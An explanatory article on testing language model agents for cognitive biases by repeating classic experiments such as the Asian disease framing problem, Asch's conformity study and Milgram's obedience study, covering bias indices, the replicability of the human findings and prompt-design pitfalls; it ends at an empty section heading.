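# Measuring cognitive biases in language model agents by repeating classic social science experiments

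## What it means to test an agent for a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability or consistency. Psychologists and economists have documented many such biases in people, mostly with short experiments that others can repeat. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these experiments to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used the answers to measure how strong each bias is. Some researchers want to know whether a model can be trusted with decisions, and others want to know whether it can stand in for people in a simulation.

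### The Asian disease experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) describe one of the most famous of these experiments in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine an unusual Asian disease that threatened to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students chose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 percent of them chose A, the sure option.

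Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described by how many people would die. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose Program C, the sure option.

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. The gambles also save 200 people on average (a third of 600), so the average number saved is no reason to prefer either option. A student can reasonably pick A out of dislike for gambling with lives, or B out of a preference for taking the chance, but can't reasonably switch because the word "saved" has become "die". Each student saw only one version, so no individual switched. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, a drop from 72 to 22 percent means that the wording would have changed the answer of at least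 half of the students. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The psychologist David Mandel raised a serious objection to calling this a bias. He argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version, and the students were being sensible. With the original wording, Mandel found that 58 percent chose the sure option under gains and 26 percent under losses. With the word "exactly" added, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong effect when the wording included "exactly". It also noted that the drop in the size of the effect in Mandel's own data was not statistically significant. The usual interpretation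 therefore seems to hold, though anyone rewriting the problem for a new kind of participant should keep the ambiguity in mind.

The Asian disease problem is a *paradigm*, a standard experimental design for producing and measuring one effect, here the framing effect. A *battery* is a set of experiments that researchers run together to measure several biases. Each experiment compares two versions of a task. The *treatment condition* contains the cue that is supposed to cause the bias, and the *control condition* leaves it out. For example, in an experiment on the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because money has already gone into it, the treatment mentions earlier spending and the control does not. But in a framing experiment, both versions have to describe the outcomes somehow, so treating the gain wording as the control is only a convention.

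A *bias index* is any number computed from the responses to express the strength of a bias. The simplest one here is a subtraction:

index = share choosing the sure option under gain wording − share choosing it under loss wording

For the 1981 students, that gives 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Zero means the wording made no difference overall, and a negative number means it shifted choices in the opposite direction.

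### A language model as the participant

In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that receives a situation, and often a role, a memory or tools, and whose outputs researchers treat as its choices. The setup can be very simple. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described four emergencies to six models from 2024 or 2025, each with 600 units of something at risk (people, equipment, hectares of forest, thousands of dollars), and asked for a single letter, A or B. Every run was a new conversation. When the models were given only the scenario, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took the safe option in 84 percent of runs when the options were worded as gains and 5 percent when they were worded as losses, a gap of 79 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap, 27 points. The other four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o,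 GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 235B, fell in between.

When the participant is one model rather than 152 students, the percentage for each answer can be calculated from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. After a prompt that ends by asking for A or B, it might give "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) keep only the permitted answers and divide the probability of each by their total. Here that gives *option probabilities* of 67 percent for A (0.60/0.90) and 33 percent for B. A low total means that the model would often write something other than a permitted answer, so Aher and colleagues advise rewording the prompt until the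 total is close to 1 before looking at any results. If a company does not expose its model's probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

How much the repeated answers vary depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls the randomness of the output. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, while at temperature 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities. If a model gives the sure option a probability of 55 percent under gain wording and 45 percent under loss wording, the index comes out near 10 points at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the same model always picks the sure option under gain wording and never under loss wording, so the index is 100. A much bigger shift, from 95 to 55 percent, gives an index of 0 at temperature 0, because the sure option is still the more probable choice under both wordings.

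Researchers who simulate people usually add a *persona*, a description in the prompt of the person the agent should play. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring and adjusting biases in simulated people, uses a persona from earlier work. The prompt describes the agent as John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper who enjoys helping others. A second agent has the same description, except that John Lin is a professor of economics. Any bias index measured on such an agent reflects both the model and the persona.

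### Biased compared with what?

*The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) gives the standard view in psychology. A *normative model* is a rule for evaluating judgments, which philosophers and mathematicians have to justify without looking at what people do. A bias is a systematic departure from that rule, as opposed to random error. Sometimes the rule is the right answer, as when someone estimates the population of a city. Decisions rarely have a right answer that is independent of the decision maker's values, so the rule is more often one of coherence. A test of coherence, such as the Asian disease problem, checks whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, whatever that person values.

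The researcher's choice of rule matters a good deal. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compare 20 models with an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. This standard is much stricter than the coherence Tversky and Kahneman require. Someone who consistently gives up a little money for certainty fails it without violating their requirement.

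An agent's answer can also be compared with the typical human answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with both the rational answer and the human one, and classifies it as rational, human-like (the mistake that most people make) or neither. Responses in the last category are not rare, so an agent that answers irrationally does not necessarily resemble people. Ge and colleagues also gave the same choices to 360 people, and found that conversational models, those without special training for mathematical reasoning, resembled neither the payoff maximizer nor the people. Among the frontier models in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to human choices, with a correlation of only 0.42.

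Finally, researchers can compare the agent's answers with and without the cue. This comparison requires no human data or theory of the correct choice, only the assumption that the cue should not affect the answer.

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same data. In September and October 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues gave the original framing problem to Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). Jev chose the sure option in 100 percent of responses under gain wording and 97 percent under loss wording. Its choices did very well by the standard of coherence but were nothing like those of the students in 1981, which shifted by 50 percentage points. However, the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by about 34 points compared with the gain wording.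 Jev chooses whichever option has the higher probability, and the gamble nearly always stayed below one half, so almost none of this shift reached its choices. Whether Jev has a framing bias therefore depends on both the standard and the output being examined. The shift hardly matters for a program that reads only the choice, but it matters a lot for one that acts on the probabilities, for example by passing uncertain cases to a person.

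### Deciding well and imitating people

The first studies had two different aims. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant to find out how it solved problems. They gave it twelve classic written scenarios, and it answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six. They then used pairs of gambles to repeat an analysis by Kahneman and Tversky, and found three of the six biases they looked for, including framing. Aher and colleagues instead proposed "Turing experiments", in which a model has to reproduce the behavior of a whole sample of people. To get a sample from one model, they varied the name in the prompt, so that Ms. Olson judged whether a sentence was grammatical in one prompt and someone with another title and surname did in the next. They simulated the Ultimatum Game (one player offers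 to split some money and the other can refuse), misleading sentences, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment and the "wisdom of crowds", where many people guess a quantity. The largest model they tested reproduced the human findings in the first three.

Less bias is better in an agent that will make or support decisions, because users are unlikely to want advice that changes with the wording of the same facts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for high-stakes advice and stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of the matched groups of prompts, mostly to or from an uncertain answer rather than from one recommendation to its opposite.

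An agent with no bias is a poor substitute for a human participant in a simulation. Aher and colleagues' wisdom-of-crowds experiment failed for this reason with some of the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the simulated people gave the exact values of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum (660 degrees Celsius). Aher and colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it comes from training models to be more truthful, which is what someone asking for facts would want.

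So the two purposes need different scores. For a decision maker, the natural score is the distance of the index from zero. For a simulated person, it is the distance from the human index. Take 50 points as the human figure. Jev's choices in the framing problem have an index of 3, which is 3 away from zero and 47 away from people. GPT-4o, in Chandramouli and Gernand's test without extra information, has an index of 41, which makes it a much worse decision maker and a much better imitation. (The comparison is rough, since their scenarios were not the 1981 ones.)

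Even when the goal is to imitate people, the index omits how often they choose the safe option under each wording, because it measures only the difference. GPT-4o chose the safe option 100 percent of the time under gain wording and 59 percent under loss wording, a difference of 41 points. The students in the 1981 experiment chose it 72 and 22 percent of the time, a difference of 50 points. A crowd of simulated people built on GPT-4o would therefore show a framing effect of about the right size, but none of them would gamble under gain wording, whereas more than a quarter of the students did.

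A model may also suit one purpose on some questions and the other purpose on others. Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four of six preference questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly. Averaging over all sixteen questions would hide the difference between the two types.

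### Bias as a pattern in behavior

Liu and colleagues use what they call a functional definition of cognitive bias, in which a bias is whatever a validated experiment measures, identified by patterns in the agent's observable responses. For example, an agent shows a framing effect if its choices shift with the wording in the way that people's do. The definition does not require anything inside the model to correspond to what happens in a human mind.

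The restriction to behavior matters because the human result came with a psychological explanation. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for certain. A language model could make the same choices for a similar reason, or because it learned from text in which people choose this way, or because it learned from descriptions of the experiment. The functional definition counts all three as the same bias.

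This definition is practical because it works on models whose internals are secret and requires no more of a model than psychologists require of a student filling in a questionnaire. But an answer that matches people's is weak evidence of what the agent will do when the question changes. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball. GPT-3 answered 10 cents, as people do when they go with their first thought (the correct answer is 5 cents). It gave the same answer when they changed the puzzle so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which makes no sense.

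## Choosing the biases and the experiments

If a bias is whatever a validated experiment measures, what a score can mean depends largely on which experiment is chosen. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues) mentions the Cognitive Bias Codex, a classification that covers more than 180 biases. Most test batteries for language models cover a dozen or fewer.

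### What the existing batteries cover

Some researchers take their questions from the psychology literature. Bini and colleagues picked sixteen and made sure to cover the three biases that matter most in financial markets: the preferences that prospect theory describes (Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses), overconfidence, and overextrapolation, the habit of expecting a recent trend to continue.

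Other researchers write new material. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) uses 220 short scenarios developed with psychologists, such as a tradesman guessing the average weight of a tool. Each scenario has blanks, which the researchers filled in 25 ways. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) presents a general system for generating tests and uses it to produce 30,000 of them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its battery from four existing datasets, including Malberg and colleagues'. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes PsyAgentBench, a planned battery of 14 classic effects, of which Bose completed five.

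| Battery | Biases | Source experiments | Items | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBRA (Liu and colleagues) | Authority, bandwagon, confirmation, framing | Milgram's obedience study, Stanford prison experiment; Asch's lines, hotel towels; Wason's cards, biased information; Asian disease, insurance | 75 prompts for Milgram, 30 for Stanford | Pilot (Asian disease only): Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 |
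| Bini and colleagues | Six questions on preferences, ten on beliefs | Kahneman and Tversky's gambles and other classic questions | 16 questions, plus two tasks from experimental economics | 12, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families (2023–2024) |
| Malberg and colleagues | 30, including anchoring, sunk cost and status quo bias | Generated decision scenarios | 30,000 tests | 20 |
| Knipper and colleagues | Anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory, representativeness | New scenarios based on classic findings | 220 scenarios, expanded to 27,500 prompts | 45, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 |
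| CogBias (Huang and colleagues) | Four families (judgment, information processing, social, response) with eleven categories | Four existing datasets | 5,300 in the combined set | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| PsyAgentBench (Bose) | Conformity, anchoring, framing, sunk cost, in-group favoritism | Asch's lines, Asian disease, minimal groups and others | 8–12 per condition; 41,904 trials | gpt-oss-120B; for Asch also Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B |
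| Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues | Acquiescence, availability, bandwagon | None; a misleading sentence added to yes-or-no questions | 3,748 | Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4o |

All the models that the table names date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

The studies often test framing, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and conformity (usually called the "bandwagon effect"). Outside Malberg and colleagues' long list, obedience to authority appears only in CoBRA and in-group favoritism only in PsyAgentBench. Only Knipper and colleagues test overattribution (explaining someone's behavior by their character instead of their circumstances).

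Papers can use the same name for a bias but measure different things. CoBRA measures confirmation bias with Wason's card puzzle, which is a test of logic. Knipper and colleagues measure it by telling the model that it probably has the flu, adding that a doctor sees possible signs of strep throat, and asking which medication it wants. A model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

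### Which experiments fit into a prompt

Researchers mostly test models for biases that psychologists already measured with pen and paper. The Asian disease problem, for example, is a paragraph of text with one answer, so a researcher can give it to a model almost unchanged. Knipper and colleagues deliberately followed this tradition of single questions, often in multiple-choice form. They left out biases that are special cases of a broader one, lack robust replications, or arise from mechanisms with no counterpart in a language model.

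Experiments that depend on a physical situation, such as Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, need much more rewriting. In Franzen and Mader's (2023) version, described in *The power of social influence*, the participant sat in a row with five confederates, who were secretly working with the experimenters. Everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a reference line, and the participant answered after four confederates had given the same wrong answer. A language model isn't physically in a room with other people, so it has nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Bose keeps the experiment's structure by having five scripted participants write their answers into a shared transcript before the model replies. CoBRA departs further from the original, with an example prompt that tells the agent that everyone else in the room agrees that the Earth is flat.

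In the hotel towel study, researchers recorded whether guests hung up their towels or left them on the floor, but CoBRA's agent can only say what it would do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest adding measures of behavior later. Real stakes are also hard to reproduce. Franzen and Mader found that paying people for correct answers reduced conformity, but it isn't clear what payment would mean to a model. The format can also be an obstacle, since Bini and colleagues' two economic tasks use charts and six of their twelve models couldn't read images.

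A faithful adaptation can also fail for reasons that never arise with people. Bose found that a strong persona can mask the effect of the cue being tested, and that refusals can remove many answers from one condition and few from another.

### How well the human results hold up

Liu and colleagues chose CoBRA's experiments by three criteria: historical significance, "validation and replicability", and adaptability to language models. They call an experiment "validated" if its design reliably measures the intended bias and the bias reflects a fundamental human trait. They argue that these criteria prevent cherry-picking. All eight experiments are well known and can be turned into some kind of prompt, so the first and third criteria don't exclude much. The second depends on findings about people, and the evidence for those findings varies a great deal from one experiment to the next.

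The Asian disease problem easily meets the selection criteria. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an *effect size*, the difference between conditions, of about 0.6 standard deviations. Two large sources agree on that figure. One is Many Labs, a replication project that counted every result, not only the successes. The other is a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

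The effect is smaller in percentage points than it was in 1981. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of more than 40 experiments of this type found that 63 percent of people chose the sure option under gain wording and 41 percent under loss wording, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. A later study varied the numbers and replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, and still found an average gap of about 26 points. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a disease or on the number 600, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rewrite the problem for a model.

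The effect also doesn't seem to depend on participants seeing the problem for the first time. *Online panels in social science research* found the effect in every sample it tested, including workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About a quarter of those workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

The effect's implications for human rationality are less settled. Kühberger thinks it reflects adaptive ways of handling information, and describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 who would die.

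A more immediate problem with using this record to support CoBRA is that the example prompt Liu and colleagues give leaves out the gamble. Program A will save 200 of 600 people and Program B will result in 400 people dying, so the two programs have the same outcome. The human studies measured how wording affects people's choices between a certain outcome and a risky one, so they don't show how people would answer a question with no risk in it.

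Asch's experiment has also replicated well. His 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of the trials in which the group was wrong. Franzen and Mader, who recruited 210 people at the University of Bern, found 33 percent, or 25 percent with money at stake. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which averaged 25 percent. Lönnqvist (2026) accepts the numbers but objects to how textbooks retell them in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of the most famous studies in social psychology. About two thirds of the answers were independent of the group, so an agent that always followed the majority would be further from Asch's participants than one that never did.

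The hotel towel study is much less reliable. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius found that 44.1 percent of guests reused their towels when a card said that almost 75 percent of other guests did so, compared with 35.1 percent when the card only appealed to the environment. In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the experiment in two German hotels. In the larger one, the reuse rate was 81.9 percent with the messages about other guests and 83.7 percent with the environmental appeal. Goldstein and colleagues had also found that mentioning guests who had stayed in the same room helped, but in the larger German hotel this wording did worse than mentioning hotel guests in general. Rates above 80 percent left less room for any message to help, but earlier replications also had mixed results.

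An analysis that pooled the guests from seven towel studies produced a Bayes factor of 36.89, meaning the data were about 37 times more probable if the messages worked than if they did not. Carlsson et al. (2017) showed that this pooling was a mistake, because the studies differed in how many guests reused towels anyway and in how they divided guests between the messages. Combining the seven results properly gave a Bayes factor between 7 and 12 at best, and the evidence became inconclusive if the true effect varied even a little between studies. They found no sign of publication bias, so the effect may well be real, but it is small. One of their estimates implies that the message would raise a reuse rate of 35 percent to about 40 percent.

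Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments raise a different difficulty, which is that researchers disagree about why participants obeyed. An experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts (the shocks were fake). In some versions, about two thirds of participants gave the maximum shock. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* reanalyzes an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, who compared participants who fully believed the shocks were real with those who had doubts. In 18 of 23 versions, the believers gave lower shocks on average. *Meta-Milgram*, a synthesis of the experiments, adds that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard prompts he was supposed to use when someone hesitated.

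Some psychologists also doubt that participants were simply obeying authority, and think they continued because they believed in the science. *Engaged followership and toxic science* cites an analysis of interviews in which 11 of 46 participants said, without being asked, that they gave the shocks because the experiment was important. Obedience fell to 48 percent when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale University to commercial premises, and to 20 percent when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. Disbelief can't easily account for everything that participants did and later reported. Lönnqvist grants that the studies show the influence of a situation on behavior, but obedience to authority is only one of several explanations for the results.

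The Stanford prison experiment is the least well validated of these studies. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards, and Lönnqvist describes archival evidence that the researchers coached them to create fear, boredom and a sense of powerlessness, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. The published report nevertheless presented the guards' aggression as a natural result of wearing the uniform, and in the usual account the role alone made them cruel. In the later BBC Prison Study, nobody coached the guards, and coercion did not take hold. Thibault Le Texier did much of the archival work and interviewed about half of the original participants. Retraction Watch also discusses the study in *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*

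The Asian disease problem and Asch's line experiment meet CoBRA's second criterion in their original form. The towel study is a doubtful case. Milgram's participants obeyed, but it's unclear what their obedience measured. The Stanford prison experiment does not meet the criterion.

### Building a score on a disputed result

A score from a disputed experiment can still describe the agent accurately. CoBRA's prompts based on the Stanford prison experiment put the agent in charge of a group, for example as a guard whose prisoners refuse to follow their schedule, and offer five responses that range from strict enforcement to withdrawal. If an agent keeps choosing strict enforcement, that is worth knowing before anyone gives it authority over people.

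The dispute matters much more to researchers who want agents to behave like people, because they need a measured human effect to match. The Stanford experiment can't provide one. In the towel study, the effect might be five points or zero, so an agent that ignores the message could be behaving just as hotel guests do.

Even a solid experiment can give the wrong human figure to compare agents with. Bose chose a human figure for each effect in advance, using the original study or the strongest meta-analysis available. The figures for Asch (about 37 percent) and framing (50 points) are close to the original results, but the meta-analyses above found 25 percent and 22 points. An agent that matched the average framing replication would therefore appear to have less than half the human effect.

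Liu and colleagues have a partial defense, because CoBRA measures every bias with two experiments. If agents that score higher on one also score higher on the other, the two confirm each other as measures of agents, but this doesn't make the human evidence stronger. The two authority experiments, Milgram and Stanford, are also an odd match. Liu and colleagues define the authority effect as giving extra weight to what authoritative figures say. The Milgram prompts fit this definition, since the agent rates its agreement with a claim from, say, a geophysicist or a space agency, but in the Stanford prompts the agent is the authority. Milgram's results don't do much to support the Milgram prompts either, because nobody in those prompts gives an order or a shock.

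There is still a good argument for keeping a disputed experiment in a battery, because it can show whether an agent behaves more like the textbook account or more like real people. Language models learn from text that includes many retellings of famous studies, so an agent may repeat the textbook result. An experiment can reveal this only when the textbook account differs from how people behave, and for the Asian disease problem the two roughly agree. They differ for the prison experiments, so an agent that plays a guard and becomes harsh without coaching looks more like the textbook account of the Stanford prison experiment than like the guards in the BBC study. A battery can use the experiment this way as long as it names the score after the task, such as "strictness as a guard", and does not present it as a known human trait.

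### Wrong answers and inconsistent preferences

The choice of experiment also determines what kind of failure a score can reveal. Wason's card puzzle has a correct answer. Four cards show A, 4, K and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an even number on the other. The cards to turn over are A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, so choosing the 4 is a mistake regardless of the solver's preferences. Bini and colleagues' ten questions on beliefs also have correct answers, which are set by probability theory.

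Their questions on preferences work differently. In the first question of one pair, taken from Kahneman and Tversky, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50 percent chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and the gamble in the second. As in the Asian disease problem, making both choices is inconsistent, at least for someone who cares only about the final amount.

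It takes at least two answers to reveal an inconsistent preference, though one can reveal a mistake. Knipper and colleagues' example for prospect theory uses only one choice, between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. They count choosing the sure 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. Ge and colleagues use the same strict standard, which a consistently cautious person fails. Knipper and colleagues' example for framing does have a better answer. One surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and the other an 83 percent success rate, so the first surgeon's patients survive more often (89 percent). This makes the question easy to score, but it measures something different from the Asian disease problem, where neither option is better on average. A model that converts the percentages correctly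 might still choose differently in the disease problem when the wording changes.

Huang and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty by defining bias as a departure from a computable correct answer. Yet their judgment family includes the sunk cost effect and status quo bias, where the correct answer often depends on what the person wants. In practice, they count a judgment as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the same question without the biasing cue. This tests consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

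Some experiments measure behavior that is neither mistaken nor inconsistent. A guest who reuses a towel because other guests do has made no error, and may have learned something about what the hotel expects. In CoBRA's Milgram prompts, agreeing with an expert that the Earth is flat is a mistake. But another prompt includes the claim that cryptocurrencies are a scam, and giving some weight to an expert's opinion on that is often sensible. Another includes a forecast of rain in London on March 15, 2030, which nobody can yet check. An average over all 75 prompts therefore combines errors with reasonable trust.

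## Turning an experiment into prompts and recording the answers

The Asian disease problem needs less rewriting than most experiments, but adapting it for a model still requires several decisions, some of which can create or hide a bias.

### Writing the two prompts

A framing experiment works only if its two versions differ in nothing but the wording of the outcomes. In both versions of Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak story, a community expects an outbreak to affect 600 people. Under gain wording, the model chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600. Under loss wording, it chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies.

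The two versions are not perfectly matched, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that they may not read as exact complements. In the 1981 story the disease was going to kill 600 people, but here it only affects them. That leaves even more room to read the gain wording as "at least 200", the ambiguity that Mandel pointed out. Making the disease fatal to all 600 and adding "exactly" before each number would remove most of the ambiguity.

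Leaving one detail out of a prompt can change the question. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), an early version of the prompts for a study of financial choices did not state that the odds were 50 percent. Models may also make assumptions about details that the researcher meant to hold constant. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) gives the example of a product that costs $5 in one condition and $8 in the other. A model may assume that competitors' prices have risen too, so the experiment no longer measures the effect of one price. Lin recommends explicitly ruling out such assumptions in the prompt.

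The prompt should also make the model a participant in the experiment instead of asking about it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds published studies with their original materials and conditions, and records the agent's answer on every trial. It never asks what the study concluded, which a model could answer from memory.

For biases with a true control condition, it helps to write both prompts from one template. Malberg and colleagues test anchoring by asking a manager what share of a budget to allocate, with eleven options from 0 to 100 percent. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87 percent. GPT-4o fills the gaps in the story once, and the program copies those details into the other version, so both describe the same marketing budget, for instance. The tested model then answers each version in a separate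 *call* (one request sent to the model). Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to create a control for framing by adding a neutral version to pairs such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". But even a neutral sentence has to give the probability of some outcome, and theirs gives the probability of the good one, so they treat comparisons with it as secondary.

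### Changing the story

The Asian disease problem probably appears many times in a model's training data, so Lin advises against reusing classic items word for word. Bose replaces the outbreak with a fictional logistics failure, and Chandramouli and Gernand add scenarios involving a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire.

Each new story has to appear in both gain and loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand's 198 student participants saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses. Students who read little or no extra information before deciding chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. The wording may have caused this difference, but students may also be more willing to gamble with equipment and forest than with lives. For the models, the researchers added the four missing versions.

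Some of their changes affect more than the story. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the gamble's chance of success is "between 10% and 50%" instead of 1 in 3. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble saves an average of 180 units, compared with 200 for the safe option, so the averages are no longer equal.

Using several stories can show that an effect appears mostly in one of them. When GPT-4.1 could read more about the options before choosing, it took the safe option in 66 of 90 runs of the outbreak story with loss wording, and in at least 89 of 90 runs of each of the other seven versions. The model may have recognized the famous problem, or the mention of deaths may have affected its choices, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

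### Choosing an answer format

Most framing tests use a forced choice, where the model has to answer A or B. This format matches the 1981 experiment and is easy to score, but it misses any shift too small to change the choice, as happened with Jev.

A graded scale can detect smaller shifts. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes the disease problem with six options, from strongly favoring Program A (1) to strongly favoring Program B (6). The average was 2.85 under gain wording and 3.84 under loss wording. The averages don't show whether everyone moved one step toward the gamble or a fifth of people moved from one end of the scale to the other. CoBRA also uses graded answers.

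Numerical estimates suit anchoring experiments, which measure how far an anchor moves an answer. Bini and colleagues ask for a number in three of their sixteen questions. For the disease problem, a researcher could ask what chance of saving all 600 people would make the gamble as attractive as the sure option. Someone who cares only about the average number saved would answer one in three. But a model might calculate that figure correctly and still choose differently when the wording changes. Estimates can also be extreme. In Bose's anchoring test with invented quantities, 3 to 4 percent of items produced answers many orders of magnitude above a very small anchor, so Bose reports the median.

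Free text leaves room for answers the researcher did not anticipate, such as a request for more information. Zhang and colleagues found that the wording mostly moved advice to or from an uncertain answer, which they could not have found if A and B had been the only options. But a person or another model has to sort the replies into categories, and sorting mistakes can look like a bias.

Researchers can also record what an agent does in a task. In some of Chandramouli and Gernand's conditions, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. With a limit of three or four, every model opened the "Worst case" card in at least 90 percent of runs. This shows what information an agent looks for, which a single-letter answer can't. However, the rules of the task also affect the behavior. The models nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed,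 while the students opened none or one in 41 percent of their decisions. If a model named no card, the program asked it again, so the models did not really have the students' option of opening none.

In any of these formats, it matters whether the model reasons before it answers. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely, then use a second prompt to extract the chosen option. Chandramouli and Gernand ask for a single letter immediately and turn off Gemini's thinking step. The same model could show a framing effect in one setup and none in the other.

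### Randomizing the order and the labels

A model may favor the letter A, or the first option, regardless of the option's content. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and tasks. On the personality questionnaire, a tendency to favor one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. The tendency was weaker in the most capable models, but still substantial in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

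A model's habit of choosing one label can shrink or inflate its framing score. Suppose a model answers A out of habit in 40 percent of runs and responds to the content in the other 60 percent, where it chooses the sure option 50 percentage points more often under gain wording than under loss wording. If the sure option has the same label under both wordings, the observed gap is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. If the sure option is A under gain wording and B under loss wording, the habit adds 40 points, and the gap becomes 70.

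Chandramouli and Gernand therefore randomize the position of the safe option on every run, and Malberg and colleagues reverse the options in a random half of their tests. In the example, randomizing gives a gap of 30 points. It keeps the habit from adding to the effect but does not restore the missing 20 points. Randomizing also lets the researcher measure the habit, because the model will choose the sure option 40 points more often when it is labeled A than when it is labeled B.

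### Bini and colleagues' prompt

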